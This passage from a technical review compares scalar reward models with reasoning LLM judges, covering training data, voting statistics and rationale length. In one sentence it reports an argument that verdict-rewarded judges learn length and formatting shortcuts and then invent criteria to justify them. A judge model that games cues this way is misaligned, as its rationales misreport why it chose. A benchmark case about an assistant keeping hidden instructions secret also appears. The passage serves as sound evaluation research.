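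Mahan and colleagues' scalar model scored below 50% on RewardBench's reasoning section, so it must also have learned a cue that favored the wrong responses. That cue may have been the boxes and "# Answer" headings, but this is a guess.

The bias toward long answers varies a lot with the training data. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a scalar model trained on the English pairs preferred a short correct answer to a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was long. A second scalar model, with the same backbone and loss but trained on the pairs in other languages, dropped only from 84.7% to 78.3%. If scalar heads inherently favored length, both models should have shown a similar bias.

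Writing a rationale does not remove the bias either. On the hard pairs, the generative judge trained on the English data scored 72.1% and the scalar model 71.1%. With the data in other languages, the scalar model led by 80.0% to 75.1%. Small differences mean little here because the paper seems to average these scores differently for the two kinds of model. The scalar models' averages over easy, normal and hard pairs are 2 to 3 points above the overall scores they should match. A judge can use a rationale to apply a good criterion to a new case, but Chen and colleagues argue that a generative judge rewarded only for its verdicts quickly learns that length and formatting predict the label, and then makes up plausible criteria to justify its choice.

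Sometimes a model scores badly on new data because the new test uses a different definition of "better". The HelpSteer3 annotators who compared code considered comments and coding style as well as correctness. A scalar model trained only on their pairs scored 94.0% on RM-Bench's easy pairs but 52.2% on the hard ones, barely better than guessing. On JudgeBench's coding questions it scored 54.8%, lower than the model trained on all the English data (66.7%). The model had learned roughly what its annotators wanted, but both benchmarks count only whether the code is correct. A developer can write the new criterion into a generative judge's prompt, though a judge trained on the old one may not follow it reliably.

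### What better data does for a scalar head

Liu and colleagues at Skywork provide the best evidence that scalar heads can do well on these tests. They worked on the data and did not change the design. They collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from more than 40 public sources, and used the 26 million that passed their checks to train eight models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The models range from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters.

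Annotators first verified pairs using search engines, code execution and other tools, and the team trained a reward model on the data collected so far. The team then looked for new pairs similar to the ones this model got wrong. Several language models voted on the label for each new pair, with similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. In a second, fully automatic stage, the team mostly kept pairs whose labels agreed with their reward models and sent doubtful ones back to the language models to be judged again.

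The new model scored far above earlier scalar models. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 backbone, the average over seven benchmarks rose from 69.1% for the company's previous model to 85.8%. The RM-Bench score rose from 64.7% to 92.8%, and the new model scored 86.5% on the hard pairs. On the same benchmark, the 70-billion-parameter generative judge J1 scored 82.7% and the best 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge scored 83.9%. On the correctness half of PPE, the new scalar model scored 83.4%, while J1 scored 73.7% even with 32 votes.

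Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the model the team had started with, so quantity alone does not explain this result. By contrast, a preliminary version trained on about 290,000 checked pairs already beat the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters. In a smaller experiment, relabeling by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points. Human labels based only on the conversation and the two answers raised it by 0.4 points, and labels made with the full protocol and tools raised it by 3.2.

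Generative judging still plays a part here, because language models supplied most of the new labels. The team spent compute on written judgments only once, while building the dataset, and the finished model needs a single pass per answer.

The comparison has other limits. The training data has 26 million pairs from dozens of sources, so it is hard to call any public benchmark unfamiliar, and some training prompts may overlap with the tests. The scores also depend heavily on the backbone. With Qwen3 instead of Llama, the 8-billion-parameter scalar model scored 82.6% on RM-Bench, a surprisingly large drop of 10 points for a model of the same size trained on the same pairs. But that is still about the same as J1 and only slightly below RM-R1, which are generative judges four to nine times its size.

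Scalar heads can also generalize without tens of millions of examples. On RM-Bench, an English test, the scalar model trained on HelpSteer3's non-English pairs was 82.4% accurate, compared with 79.9% for the one trained on English pairs. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, much smaller scalar models lost 9 to 11 points when the answers were translated into French or Spanish. The studies differ in too many ways to tell whether model size, data quality or something else explains the contrast.

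### Checkable answers, safety and taste

Any ranking from 2026 depends heavily on which models it includes. Chen and colleagues report that their 8-billion-parameter RightDiff judge averages 81.1% over RewardBench and RM-Bench, ahead of every open model they list. Their list leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, whose scalar model with the same Qwen3 backbone averages 88.2% on the same two benchmarks. However, the scalar model trained on 26 million pairs, while RightDiff trained on 55,000 examples. Written reasoning may help a team get more out of a small dataset, but a team that can build a very large one may not need it.

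Scores by category show more clearly where each kind of model does well. The table lists accuracy in percent on four parts of RewardBench 2, where guessing usually gives 25%. The figures come from Liu and colleagues at Skywork. "Exact instructions" covers prompts with specific requirements that an answer either meets or doesn't.

| Model | Factuality | Exact instructions | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
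| Older Skywork scalar model (Llama 8B) | 69.9 | 42.5 | 62.8 | 93.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 scalar model (Llama 8B) | 84.6 | 66.2 | 77.6 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a judge | 65.7 | 55.3 | 81.1 | 90.9 |
| Claude Opus 4, prompted as a judge | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 |

The evidence for written judgments is strongest on tasks where the reasoning can be checked. Gemini 2.5 Flash beat both scalar models in mathematics, even though it is a general-purpose model. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting got 89.8% of the reasoning questions and all of the coding questions right, while the best comparable Skywork-Reward-V2 model got 75.5% and 78.6%. The Skywork model scored slightly higher in mathematics (89.3% against 87.5%), but the difference is only about one question.

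On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, however, the same scalar model beat o3-mini, 76.6% to 67.5%. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from its lowest to its highest setting added 20 points on the reasoning questions but less than 5 on the knowledge questions. Extra reasoning can help a judge check whether a deduction is valid, but it can't supply a fact the judge never learned. These prompted judges all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

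In safety, the evidence mostly favors scalar models. Both scalar models in the table beat both prompted judges. In Chen and colleagues' results, a 70-billion-parameter scalar model has the highest score on RewardBench's safety section (92.8%), and the best generative reward model gets 86.0%. Mahan and colleagues found the opposite, with most of their reasoning judge's lead on RewardBench coming from safety. A lack of safety examples in UltraFeedback could explain at most part of their scalar model's weakness, because *HelpSteer3-Preference* removed potentially unsafe prompts and answers from its data and its scalar models still scored between 90% and 94% on RM-Bench's safety section. Those models have 70 billion parameters and Mahan and colleagues' has 8 billion, so the larger backbone may already separate safe answers from unsafe ones well enough for a scalar head to distinguish them.

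There is little sign that written reasoning helps judges on matters of taste. One half of PPE tests agreement with real users' preferences, many of which have no checkable basis. On that half, the best 8-billion-parameter scalar model that Skywork trained on its 26 million checked pairs scored 77.3%, while GPT-4o as a prompted judge scored 67.7% and the 70-billion-parameter J1 judge scored 67.0% with 32 votes. A Skywork scalar model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 67.6%. J1 trained without human preference labels, so it had little chance to learn what people like, and no amount of reasoning about an answer would reveal that.

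## Voting over several judgments

A reasoning judge can reach different verdicts on the same case because it samples a new rationale each time. Voting combines several verdicts so that errors in individual rationales may cancel out.

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows the kind of error that averaging can cancel. Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half as long recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the task is to find the percentage of her time spent editing. The answer is 1.5 hours out of 7.5, or 20%, but the solution under review divides 90 by 7.5 and gets 12%. A scalar verifier gave this solution 0.84. In the rationale printed in the paper, the reasoning verifier points out that the editing time should be in hours and answers "No", but its average score over many rationales was 0.25. If each rationale pushed the verdict probability close to 0 or 1, as rationales often do,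 about one in four ended in "Yes". Best-of-N with one rationale per solution would sometimes pick this wrong solution, whereas averaging ranks it below any solution for which most rationales end in "Yes".

### Averaging out the rationale

Ideally, a reasoning verifier's score would be the probability of "Yes" averaged over every rationale it might write. Nobody can list them all, so Zhang and colleagues sample $K$ rationales $v^{(1)}, \dots, v^{(K)}$ and take the mean:

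$$r_K(x,y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}}, v^{(i)}, I).$$

They call this majority voting, though it averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts. If a fraction $q$ of all possible rationales ends in a firm "Yes" and the rest in a firm "No", the mean probability over $K$ rationales has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/K}$. For the Carol solution, that is 0.43 with one rationale and 0.08 with 32. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many rationales.

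Voting does not help a judge that outputs only a verdict, because a single pass gives the exact verdict probability, which repeated sampling could only estimate. It does not help a reasoning judge under greedy decoding either, because the judge always picks the most probable next token and so writes the same rationale every time. Voting needs randomly sampled judgments, and each of these can be worse than the greedy one. The fair baseline for voting is therefore the greedy judgment, but not every paper uses it.

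### Random and systematic error

Suppose a judge has probability $p$ of reaching the right verdict on a particular case each time it runs. Its runs on that case are independent, since each starts from the same prompt with fresh random numbers. For an odd number $K$ of votes, the majority is right with probability

$$P_K = \sum_{i=(K+1)/2}^{K} \binom{K}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{K-i}.$$

As $K$ grows, this probability rises toward 1 if $p$ is above one half and falls toward 0 if $p$ is below it. A test set contains both kinds of case. Suppose the judge has a 0.95 chance of a correct verdict on 80% of cases and a 0.4 chance on the other 20%. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

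| Votes | Easier cases (0.95) | Harder cases (0.4) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0 | 40.0 | 84.0 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 35.2 | 86.5 |
| 5 | 99.9 | 31.7 | 86.3 |
| 17 | 100.0 | 19.9 | 84.0 |
| 31 | 100.0 | 12.8 | 82.6 |
| Limit | 100.0 | 0.0 | 80.0 |

Three votes fix nearly all the errors on the easier cases. Further votes help little there, while the harder cases keep getting worse. By 17 votes the overall gain is gone, and with more votes the judge is less accurate than with a single run. More votes bring the result closer to the judge's usual verdict, whether or not that verdict is right, so voting removes random error but reinforces systematic error.

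The step from one vote to three changes accuracy on a case by

$$P_3 - P_1 = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

If votes are independent and each is correct with probability $p$, the accuracy gained by taking a majority of three votes instead of one is close to zero when $p$ is near 0, one half or 1. The gain peaks at 9.6 percentage points when $p$ is about 0.79, so voting helps most when a judge is usually right but makes some random errors. Later votes add less. At $p = 0.8$, going from one vote to three adds 9.6 points, going from three to five adds 4.6, and going from five to seven adds 2.5.

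### Measured gains

Mahan and colleagues found that 32 votes helped in all four of their settings. If the reported gains are percentage points, voting added 1.6 points on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and 3.8 on RewardBench after training on UltraFeedback. After training on UltraInteract's reasoning problems, it added 4.6 points on held-out pairs and 4.9 on RewardBench.

These gains are small compared with what voting would achieve if the judge's errors were purely random. STaR-DPO scored 73.9% on UltraFeedback with 32 votes, so if the 1.6-point gain applies to it, a single vote scored about 72.3%. A judge with a 72.3% chance of being right on every pair would have reached more than 99% with 31 votes. Nearly all of the judge's errors must therefore have been on pairs where it usually disagreed with the label. GPT-4 wrote those labels, so some of the disagreements may come from wrong labels,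 which voting can't fix either.

Voting seems to help more where one mistake in a chain of reasoning can change the verdict. The *HelpSteer3-Preference* judges fit this pattern, since voting helped them more on JudgeBench's harder questions than on RM-Bench. Zhang and colleagues tested their verifiers on grade-school mathematics at three model sizes, from 2 to 9 billion parameters. At each size, averaging at most two votes was enough to beat the greedy judgment.

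The hybrid design, which writes a critique and then produces a score with a scalar head, gains much less from voting. Ankner and colleagues averaged the scores from up to 16 critiques of each answer in RewardBench. Only the reasoning section improved, by at most 0.70 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.49 for the 70-billion-parameter one. These gains amount to about ten and seven of the section's 1,431 pairs, respectively. Averaging also did not improve best-of-N selection on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. Lee and colleagues had earlier found that voting did not help on the tasks they examined, none of which was a reasoning task of this kind.

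Ankner and colleagues then sorted the reasoning pairs by the average number of sentences in the two answers, as a rough measure of how many steps the solutions took. For the 8-billion-parameter model, more critiques consistently improved accuracy only on pairs whose answers averaged one or two sentences. Accuracy on longer answers fell after eight critiques. A possible explanation, based on the binomial formula, is that most critiques of a long solution miss the faulty step, so $p$ is below one half and extra critiques make the result worse.

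In a more recent benchmark, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 18 language models to check whether a long output meets one specific requirement. The 2,458 cases come from research reports averaging 7,100 tokens and records of coding sessions averaging 49,400. The best models scored 94.7% on the reports and 89.4% on the coding sessions, where the score is the average of accuracy on met requirements and accuracy on unmet ones. Majority voting improved reliability, with diminishing returns. The experiment used up to nine votes and drew its smaller groups from the same nine runs. Large groups therefore share most of their votes, and this overlap is part of why results near nine votes look steady.

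One of the benchmark's cases, which the paper presents in simplified form, shows an error that voting may not fix. A user asks a coding assistant to paste a secret key from a file. Hidden instructions forbid revealing such keys and also forbid mentioning the rule. The assistant refuses, but cites the rule as its reason. The judge must decide whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. It wrongly answers "Yes" because the assistant kept the key secret, which is a different question. If most of the judge's rationales confuse the two questions, voting will produce the same wrong answer.

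### DeepSeek-GRM

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, designed a judge called DeepSeek-GRM to benefit from repeated sampling. It is built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Given a request and any number of answers, it first writes principles, which are criteria for that case. It then critiques the answers against these principles and gives each one a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The paper calls this pointwise because every answer gets its own score, but the judge sees all the answers together. Different runs can judge the same answers by different principles. On the ocean question, one run might choose following the requested number as its main principle, and another might choose useful detail.

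A preliminary experiment suggested that principles help only if they are good. On RewardBench's harder chat section, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles, 75.9% with its own, and 77.8% with principles kept only if they had led to the right verdict. An untrained Gemma 2 scored 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0% under the same three conditions. Filtering principles this way requires the right answer, so it isn't possible in normal use. The team therefore set out to train a judge to write good principles by itself.

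Training has two stages. In the first, a larger DeepSeek model judges each case three times. The team drops wrong judgments, along with any case the model got right all three times, and fine-tunes the judge on the rest. The training data also includes one judgment per case from a model told which answer is best. With this hint, the model sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks. Leaving out the hinted judgments lowered the average benchmark score after this stage from 68.8% to 68.0%, while leaving out the unhinted ones lowered it to 67.4%.

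The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO on 237,000 cases, with four judgments in each group. For cases with several answers, the reward is 1 if the judge scores the best answer strictly higher than all the others, and −1 otherwise. The Kullback-Leibler penalty had to be fairly strong, because with a weak one the judge collapsed on some kinds of test, such as ordinary chat. Even when the first stage included no sampled judgments, reinforcement learning raised the average from 66.1% to 68.7%.

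To vote, DeepSeek-GRM adds up the scores from $k$ judgments. If $S_{i,j}$ is the score of answer $i$ in judgment $j$, the total is

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}.$$

Adding the scores from eight judgments grades answers more finely than a single score from 1 to 10, because the total can be any whole number from 8 to 80. Two answers that both get 7 in one judgment may end up with totals of 58 and 53. A program also shuffles the answers before each judgment, so the total averages over their order as well as over rationales.

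A second model, the meta reward model, screens the judgments. It has a scalar head and learned from labeled examples to predict whether a judgment ranks the best answer first. By default, the system keeps the half of the judgments that this model rates highest and adds up each answer's scores from only those judgments.

The team tested the judge on RewardBench, the two halves of PPE, and RMB. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness, and some of its cases have more than two answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

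| Judgments per case | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, greedy | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| 1, sampled | 85.2 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| 8, summed | 87.7 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| 32, summed | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| 8, best half summed | 89.8 | 66.4 | 63.0 | 68.8 | 72.0 |
| 32, best half summed | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

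Liu and colleagues report that voting over 32 judgments scores 3.1 points higher than a single sampled judgment. It scores only 1.1 points higher than the greedy judgment, so about two thirds of the reported gain recovers what random sampling had lost. This is clearest on RMB, where sampling lowered the score by 4.6 points. With the screening model, voting over 32 judgments scores 2.9 points higher than the greedy judgment.

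The team also trained a pairwise judge on the same backbone, using the pairwise part of the same reinforcement learning data. It averaged 67.8% with greedy decoding, 67.0% with one sampled judgment and 67.6% with eight votes, so voting recovered most but not all of the loss from sampling. Their version of the Critique-out-Loud design went from 68.5% with one sample to 68.8% with eight. Its critiques varied a lot between samples, but the scalar head's scores barely changed, which may also explain why Ankner and colleagues gained so little.

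The principles improved the judge, but there is little sign that they made voting more effective. Without them, the judge's score rose from 67.5% with greedy decoding to 68.0% with voting over eight judgments, a gain of 0.5 points. The full version gained 0.7 points.

On PPE Correctness, where the right answer is a matter of fact, voting over 32 judgments raised accuracy by only 0.6 points over the greedy judgment. Giving the judge the correct answer as a reference raised its accuracy from 59.8% to 91.6%. The judge could compare responses with a known answer but often couldn't identify the correct one without it, and sampling more judgments did little to fix that.

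Finer grades should matter most when the judge has to rank answers to different questions. The DeepSeek-GRM team tested this on ReaLMistake, a set of single answers that may contain an error. The test measures, in effect, how often a correct answer gets a higher score than a faulty one. DeepSeek-GRM scored 72.2% with one judgment and 74.4% with eight, which is about the same as GPT-4o's 74.3% with one.

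The paper also argues that extra judgments can replace a larger model. With 32 summed judgments, the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 88.5% on RewardBench, compared with 88.4% for one greedy judgment from a DeepSeek judge with 671 billion parameters. With screening, it reached 89.8% using eight judgments. The comparison favors the smaller judge, because the team's larger judges skipped reinforcement learning for lack of resources and trained on only 50,000 sampled judgments. Without reinforcement learning, the smaller judge scored 85.3% with eight judgments, the same as the team's 236-billion-parameter judge and 3 points below the largest one.

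### Ways of combining judgments

Adding scores takes into account how strongly each judgment prefers an answer, while counting verdicts ignores it. Suppose three judgments of the ocean answers give A and B scores of 7 and 6, 7 and 6, and 4 and 9. A wins the count by two to one, but B wins on total score, 21 to 18. Whether the total is the better guide depends on the third rationale. If it identifies a real problem that the others missed, the extra weight is justified. If it favors B only for its length, one bad judgment has outweighed two good ones. Screening the judgments is partly meant to prevent this.

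Adding scores works best when the model grades all the answers in the same rationale, as in DeepSeek-GRM. A lenient rationale then raises every answer's score, and much of the effect cancels when the answers are compared. If the model grades each answer in a separate rationale, an answer can win because its rationales happened to be more lenient.

Averaging the verdict probabilities also keeps some of the detail that counting verdicts loses. With eight judgments, the pairwise judge that Liu and colleagues trained scored 68.1% with averaging and 67.6% with counting. Some of that half point may come from ties, because the probabilities can still decide a case when the votes split four to four.

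Wang, Zhang and Choi's experiment with answer order supports the same conclusion. Judging a pair in both orders is in effect a vote of two, and averaging the two distributions before picking a winner was far more accurate than picking a winner each time. In general, it is better to combine the numbers before choosing a winner. This matters less for verdict probabilities after a rationale, which are often so close to 0 or 1 that averaging them gives nearly the same result as counting verdicts. Written scores for each answer preserve more information, because they can distinguish a slight preference (7 against 6) from a strong one (9 against 4).

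### Correlated errors and panels

Votes on one case are independent once $p$ is fixed, but votes over a whole test set are correlated, because a wrong vote suggests that the case is hard. In the worked example, 84% of all votes are right. Three quarters of the wrong votes fall on the harder cases, so when the first vote is wrong, the second is right only 54% of the time.

The effect on averaging has a simple formula. Mark each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two votes on the same case. The average of $K$ votes then varies as much as the average of

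$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. In the worked example $\rho$ is 0.36, so 32 votes are worth about 2.6 independent ones, and no number of votes is worth more than 2.8. A developer with labeled cases can estimate $\rho$ by running the judge twice on each case, before paying for 32 runs.

Using a panel of different models can make the errors less correlated, since a case that misleads one model may not mislead another. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they all fail on the same cases, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. Real models probably fall in between, because they are trained on much of the same text and often on each other's outputs.

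Adding a weak member can also make a panel worse than its best member. If three models are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time, again with independent errors, their majority is right 86.8% of the time, which is worse than the best model alone. The two weaker models outvote the best one when it is right more often than when it is wrong.

The results from Peng and colleagues give some reason to expect different models to fail on different cases. They sorted the requirements for coding sessions into four types, and a different model came first on each: GLM-5.1 on completing the task, GPT-5.4 on planning, Gemini 3.1 Pro on using tools and Claude Opus 4.7 on following rules. But GPT-5.4 was first or within 1 point of the leader on all four types, and scores by type can't show whether the models go wrong on the same individual cases. For the benchmark's human labels, two groups of people labeled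 every case independently and agreed on 90.4%, and the team rechecked the evidence for the rest. Disagreement within a panel of models can likewise flag the cases that need a closer look.

DeepSeek-GRM's screening model may help partly by judging the answers itself, as well as by removing careless critiques. The two fully scalar models that the team trained scored about 65% to 67% on PPE Correctness and only 58% on RMB, whereas DeepSeek-GRM was weaker on PPE Correctness and stronger on RMB. When the screening model picked just one judgment out of 32, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.2% on PPE Correctness and fell from 69.7% to 65.2% on RMB, so both scores moved toward those of the scalar models. Keeping 16 judgments raised both scores, to 63.2% and 70.3%. This suggests that the system gains partly from combining two kinds of model with different weaknesses.

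*Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) describes a design that samples repeatedly from the reward head, so the same answer can receive different scores without the model writing a rationale. As with written judgments, averaging more samples can reduce the randomness in the score but can't correct an error that all of them share. Without a rationale, the model also can't work through intermediate steps in writing, such as converting 90 minutes to 1.5 hours.

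## Longer reasoning or more votes

A developer who allows about 1,600 tokens per judgment can have the judge write sixteen 100-token rationales and vote after each, or write one 1,600-token rationale and give a single verdict.

*Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes part of a judgment that shows what longer reasoning can do. The points (0, 0), (a, 11) and (b, 37) are the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the task is to find ab. One answer gives 315 and the other 363. The judge sets up the distance equations, runs into trouble, and considers whether the mistake is in its own work or in the answer. It then starts again by rotating one corner through 60 degrees, gets $a = 21\sqrt{3}$ and $b = 5\sqrt{3}$, and concludes that 315 is right. A judge that stops after 100 tokens has no room for a second attempt. If most of its short rationales accept 363 because the solution reads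 well, adding votes will not correct the error.

A judge can also revise its assessment partway through a long rationale. In another excerpt, the judge first favors recipe B for an Indonesian tofu dish because recipe A breaks off early, then points out that only A uses sweet soy sauce, which it treats as necessary for the dish. Separate votes can't revise one another this way, because each rationale is generated without the text of the others.

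With voting, an error in one short rationale affects only one vote, whereas an error near the end of a single long rationale can change the verdict. Sixteen short rationales can also be generated in parallel in the time it takes to write 100 tokens.

### Training judges to write at length

Hong and colleagues built a judge called Think-RM from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with no special training in reasoning. They took about 10,000 human preference pairs from HelpSteer2 and had QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, write ten judgments of each pair. They kept the longest judgment that reached the right verdict and dropped the pairs that QwQ-32B never got right, which left 6,000 examples. They trained Think-RM to imitate these judgments, then trained it further with GRPO on its verdicts alone. Keeping the shortest correct judgment instead of the longest gave lower accuracy on every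 benchmark.

In *Reward Reasoning Model*, Guo, Chi and colleagues (2025) trained judges without giving them written judgments to imitate. They started with Qwen models that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, then trained them with GRPO on about 420,000 preference pairs, allowing up to 8,192 tokens per judgment. After training, 63% of the 32-billion-parameter judge's judgments contained phrases such as "wait" or "make sure", compared with 53% for the model it started from.

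In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study what the extra text should contain. (This is not the group that trained the mathematics verifiers.) They built two kinds of training rationale. For breadth, a model judges the same pair of answers more than once, and a further step merges the criteria into one list, dropping repeats and the rarest ones. For depth, a model solves the task itself, then judges the two answers on at most three criteria, using its own solution as a reference.

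Breadth resembles voting because it also combines several samples, but it combines them only once, in the training data, and the judge learns to write the merged result in a single pass. The team trained one 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge on breadth rationales and another on depth rationales. They trained a third judge, Mix-GRM, on breadth rationales for preference pairs and depth rationales for pairs with a right answer. All three then went through GRPO.

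### Accuracy by number of tokens

The table compares sixteen votes with one long rationale. Each cell gives the figure for the first judge named, then the second. All the judges in the Think-RM experiments share the same backbone and training pairs. The short rationales imitate either human annotators' explanations, which are about 100 tokens each, or the explanations QwQ-32B gave after its private reasoning, which are about 400.

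| Judges compared | Test set | Tokens per judgment | Accuracy (%) | Equal compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-RM: 16 votes, human-style / one long rationale | HelpSteer2 | 1,562 / 1,019 | 80.1 / 81.5 | No, votes use more |
| Same | HelpSteer3 | 1,597 / 1,125 | 72.2 / 73.3 | No, votes use more |
| Same | RewardBench | 1,597 / 1,423 | 81.8 / 86.4 | Nearly, by chance |
| Same | RM-Bench | 1,535 / 1,799 | 68.1 / 75.1 | Nearly, by chance |
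| Think-RM: 16 votes, QwQ-style / one long rationale before GRPO | HelpSteer2 | 6,182 / 1,336 | 77.6 / 74.9 | No, votes use more |
| Same | HelpSteer3 | 6,529 / 1,588 | 72.2 / 71.5 | No, votes use more |
| Same | RewardBench | 6,767 / 2,267 | 79.3 / 85.4 | No, votes use more |
| Same | RM-Bench | 6,341 / 3,229 | 68.6 / 75.2 | No, votes use more |
| Mix-GRM experiments: breadth / depth | Preference pairs, five benchmarks | 824 / 702 | 71.0 / 71.0 | Nearly, by design |
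| Same | Correctness pairs, five benchmarks | 824 / 702 | 71.5 / 77.7 | Nearly, by design |

(The token counts in the last two rows are averages over both kinds of pair.)

The long rationale scores 7 points higher than the votes on RM-Bench with 17% more tokens, and 4.5 points higher on RewardBench with 11% fewer. But only the long judge had reinforcement learning, which might have improved a short one too. The comparison before GRPO avoids this problem, because neither judge has had reinforcement learning and both imitate the same writer. The long rationale still scores more than 6 points higher on both benchmarks, even though the votes use two to three times as many tokens.

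The result reverses on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which resemble the training data. The long judge scores lower on both until GRPO training, which puts it about a point ahead. In a second version of the experiment, where judges also grade the strength of the preference, sixteen human-style votes beat the fully trained long judge on HelpSteer2, 78.8% to 76.7%. The evidence for longer reasoning therefore comes mainly from the two tests that are less like the training data.

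Voting improved accuracy very little in these experiments. Sixteen votes added 1 point on RewardBench for both kinds of short rationale, and between 0.3 and 1 point on RM-Bench. In RM-Bench's mathematics section, the human-style judge scored 59% with either one vote or sixteen, while Think-RM scored 72%. Accuracy that close to guessing means the votes contain little signal to combine.

Longer reasoning didn't raise every weak score much either. On RM-Bench's code pairs, Think-RM scored 54.7% and the human-style votes 53.6%, both only a little better than guessing. A plausible reason is that a small Llama model can't reliably trace a program however many tokens it has. On HelpSteer3's code pairs, whose labels also reflect style, Think-RM scored 80.3%, against 75.0% for the human-style votes and 78.1% for the QwQ-style ones.

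The Think-RM results also suggest that added length stops helping at some point, since much of the length the judge had copied from QwQ-32B was unnecessary. GRPO cut the average judgment on RM-Bench from 3,229 tokens to 1,799, and accuracy stayed at 75%. On RewardBench, it cut the tokens by 37%, and accuracy rose by one point.

Guo and colleagues cut off each judge's thinking at various limits, left it 100 tokens for the verdict, and measured accuracy on RewardBench. Longer limits consistently improved accuracy for judges with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. But this test probably overstates the benefit of longer reasoning, because a judge that has learned to think for thousands of tokens and has to stop halfway does worse than one that has learned to be brief. A fairer test would train a separate judge for each length.

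A developer can also combine the two methods by voting over long rationales. Sixteen votes, which take sixteen times the compute of one, raised the 7-billion-parameter judge from 82.2% to 84.8% on RewardBench, but the 32-billion-parameter judge only from 91.2% to 91.9%. Guo and colleagues also compared judges on three parts of PPE covering exam questions, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Their larger model averaged 80.7% with a single judgment, while the 70-billion-parameter J1 judge averaged 78.2% with 32 votes. Five votes raised the larger model's average to 81.7%. The two models differ in backbone and training data, so the lead isn't all due to longer reasoning.

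### Breadth of criteria and depth of checking

In the Mix-GRM experiments, before GRPO training, breadth and depth each improved one type of judgment and worsened the other. A judge trained on ordinary rationales scored 68.2% on preference pairs and 72.2% on correctness pairs. Relative to this baseline, breadth added 1.1 points on preference but lost 2.0 on correctness, while depth lost 2.3 on preference and added 0.6 on correctness.

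Two cases from the paper show how this can happen. In one, a user asks in Japanese whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan. Answer A is in English and answer B is in Japanese. The depth judge works through the history and picks A for its detail. The breadth judge includes the reply's language among its criteria and picks B, as the annotators did. In the other, a user asks which of several chemical reactions is most likely to occur. The breadth judge picks the answer that discusses every option, although that answer includes a reaction in which magnesium displaces potassium, a more reactive metal. The depth judge solves the problem first and finds the mistake.

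GRPO removed breadth's advantage on preference pairs, where both judges then scored 71.0%. Depth still led by 6.2 points on correctness pairs while writing fewer tokens. Zhang and colleagues say that the wrong kind of reasoning for a task directly lowers performance, but after GRPO their results support this only for breadth on correctness pairs. The results favor depth for someone who can train only one of the two judges.

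Mix-GRM did better than either, with 72.6% on preference and 78.7% on correctness. Its rationales had the intended form in 73% of test cases before GRPO and 95% after, even though the reward depended only on the verdict. The paper presents this as the judge discovering how to match its reasoning to the task, but GRPO may just have strengthened a pattern from the earlier training examples, which paired breadth with preference and depth with correctness. Chen and colleagues get a similar division in RM-R1 by writing it into the prompt.

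An experiment on breadth again resembles voting. Merging criteria from more rationales, up to four, steadily improved the judge. Keeping only the ten most frequent criteria worked better than keeping them all, so the rare ones seem to have been mostly noise.

### Where added reasoning does nothing or harm

Guo and colleagues also trained DirectJudge, a judge that gives its verdict immediately, on the same data and base models as their reasoning judge. The table shows accuracy on the four sections of RewardBench, first without reasoning and then with it.

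| Size | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 86.0 / 87.7 | 69.7 / 70.4 | 85.5 / 80.7 | 79.5 / 90.0 |
| 32 billion | 96.1 / 94.7 | 85.1 / 81.1 | 89.5 / 90.7 | 90.9 / 98.3 |

Allowing thousands of tokens of reasoning raised scores on mathematics and code by 7 to 10 points. In sections outside reasoning, the effect ranged from a gain of 1.7 points to a loss of 4.8, and no section improved clearly at both sizes.

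The loss on harder chat at 32 billion parameters is surprising, because Think-RM had its biggest RewardBench lead in the same section, with 77.9% against 65.6% for sixteen human-style votes. Longer reasoning helped a small judge that was getting a third of these pairs wrong, but not a large one that already got 85% right without it. More reasoning may also give a judge more chances to make a mistake that leads to the wrong answer.

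*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* counts how often reasoning spoils a correct verdict. Its 8-billion-parameter judge can either name an answer with its first token or reason before deciding. Of the 700 quick verdicts on JudgeBench, reasoning corrected 180 and spoiled 127. The ratio of corrections to new errors was higher on RM-Bench (952 to 331, out of 7,962 verdicts) and RewardBench (671 to 402, out of 5,970).

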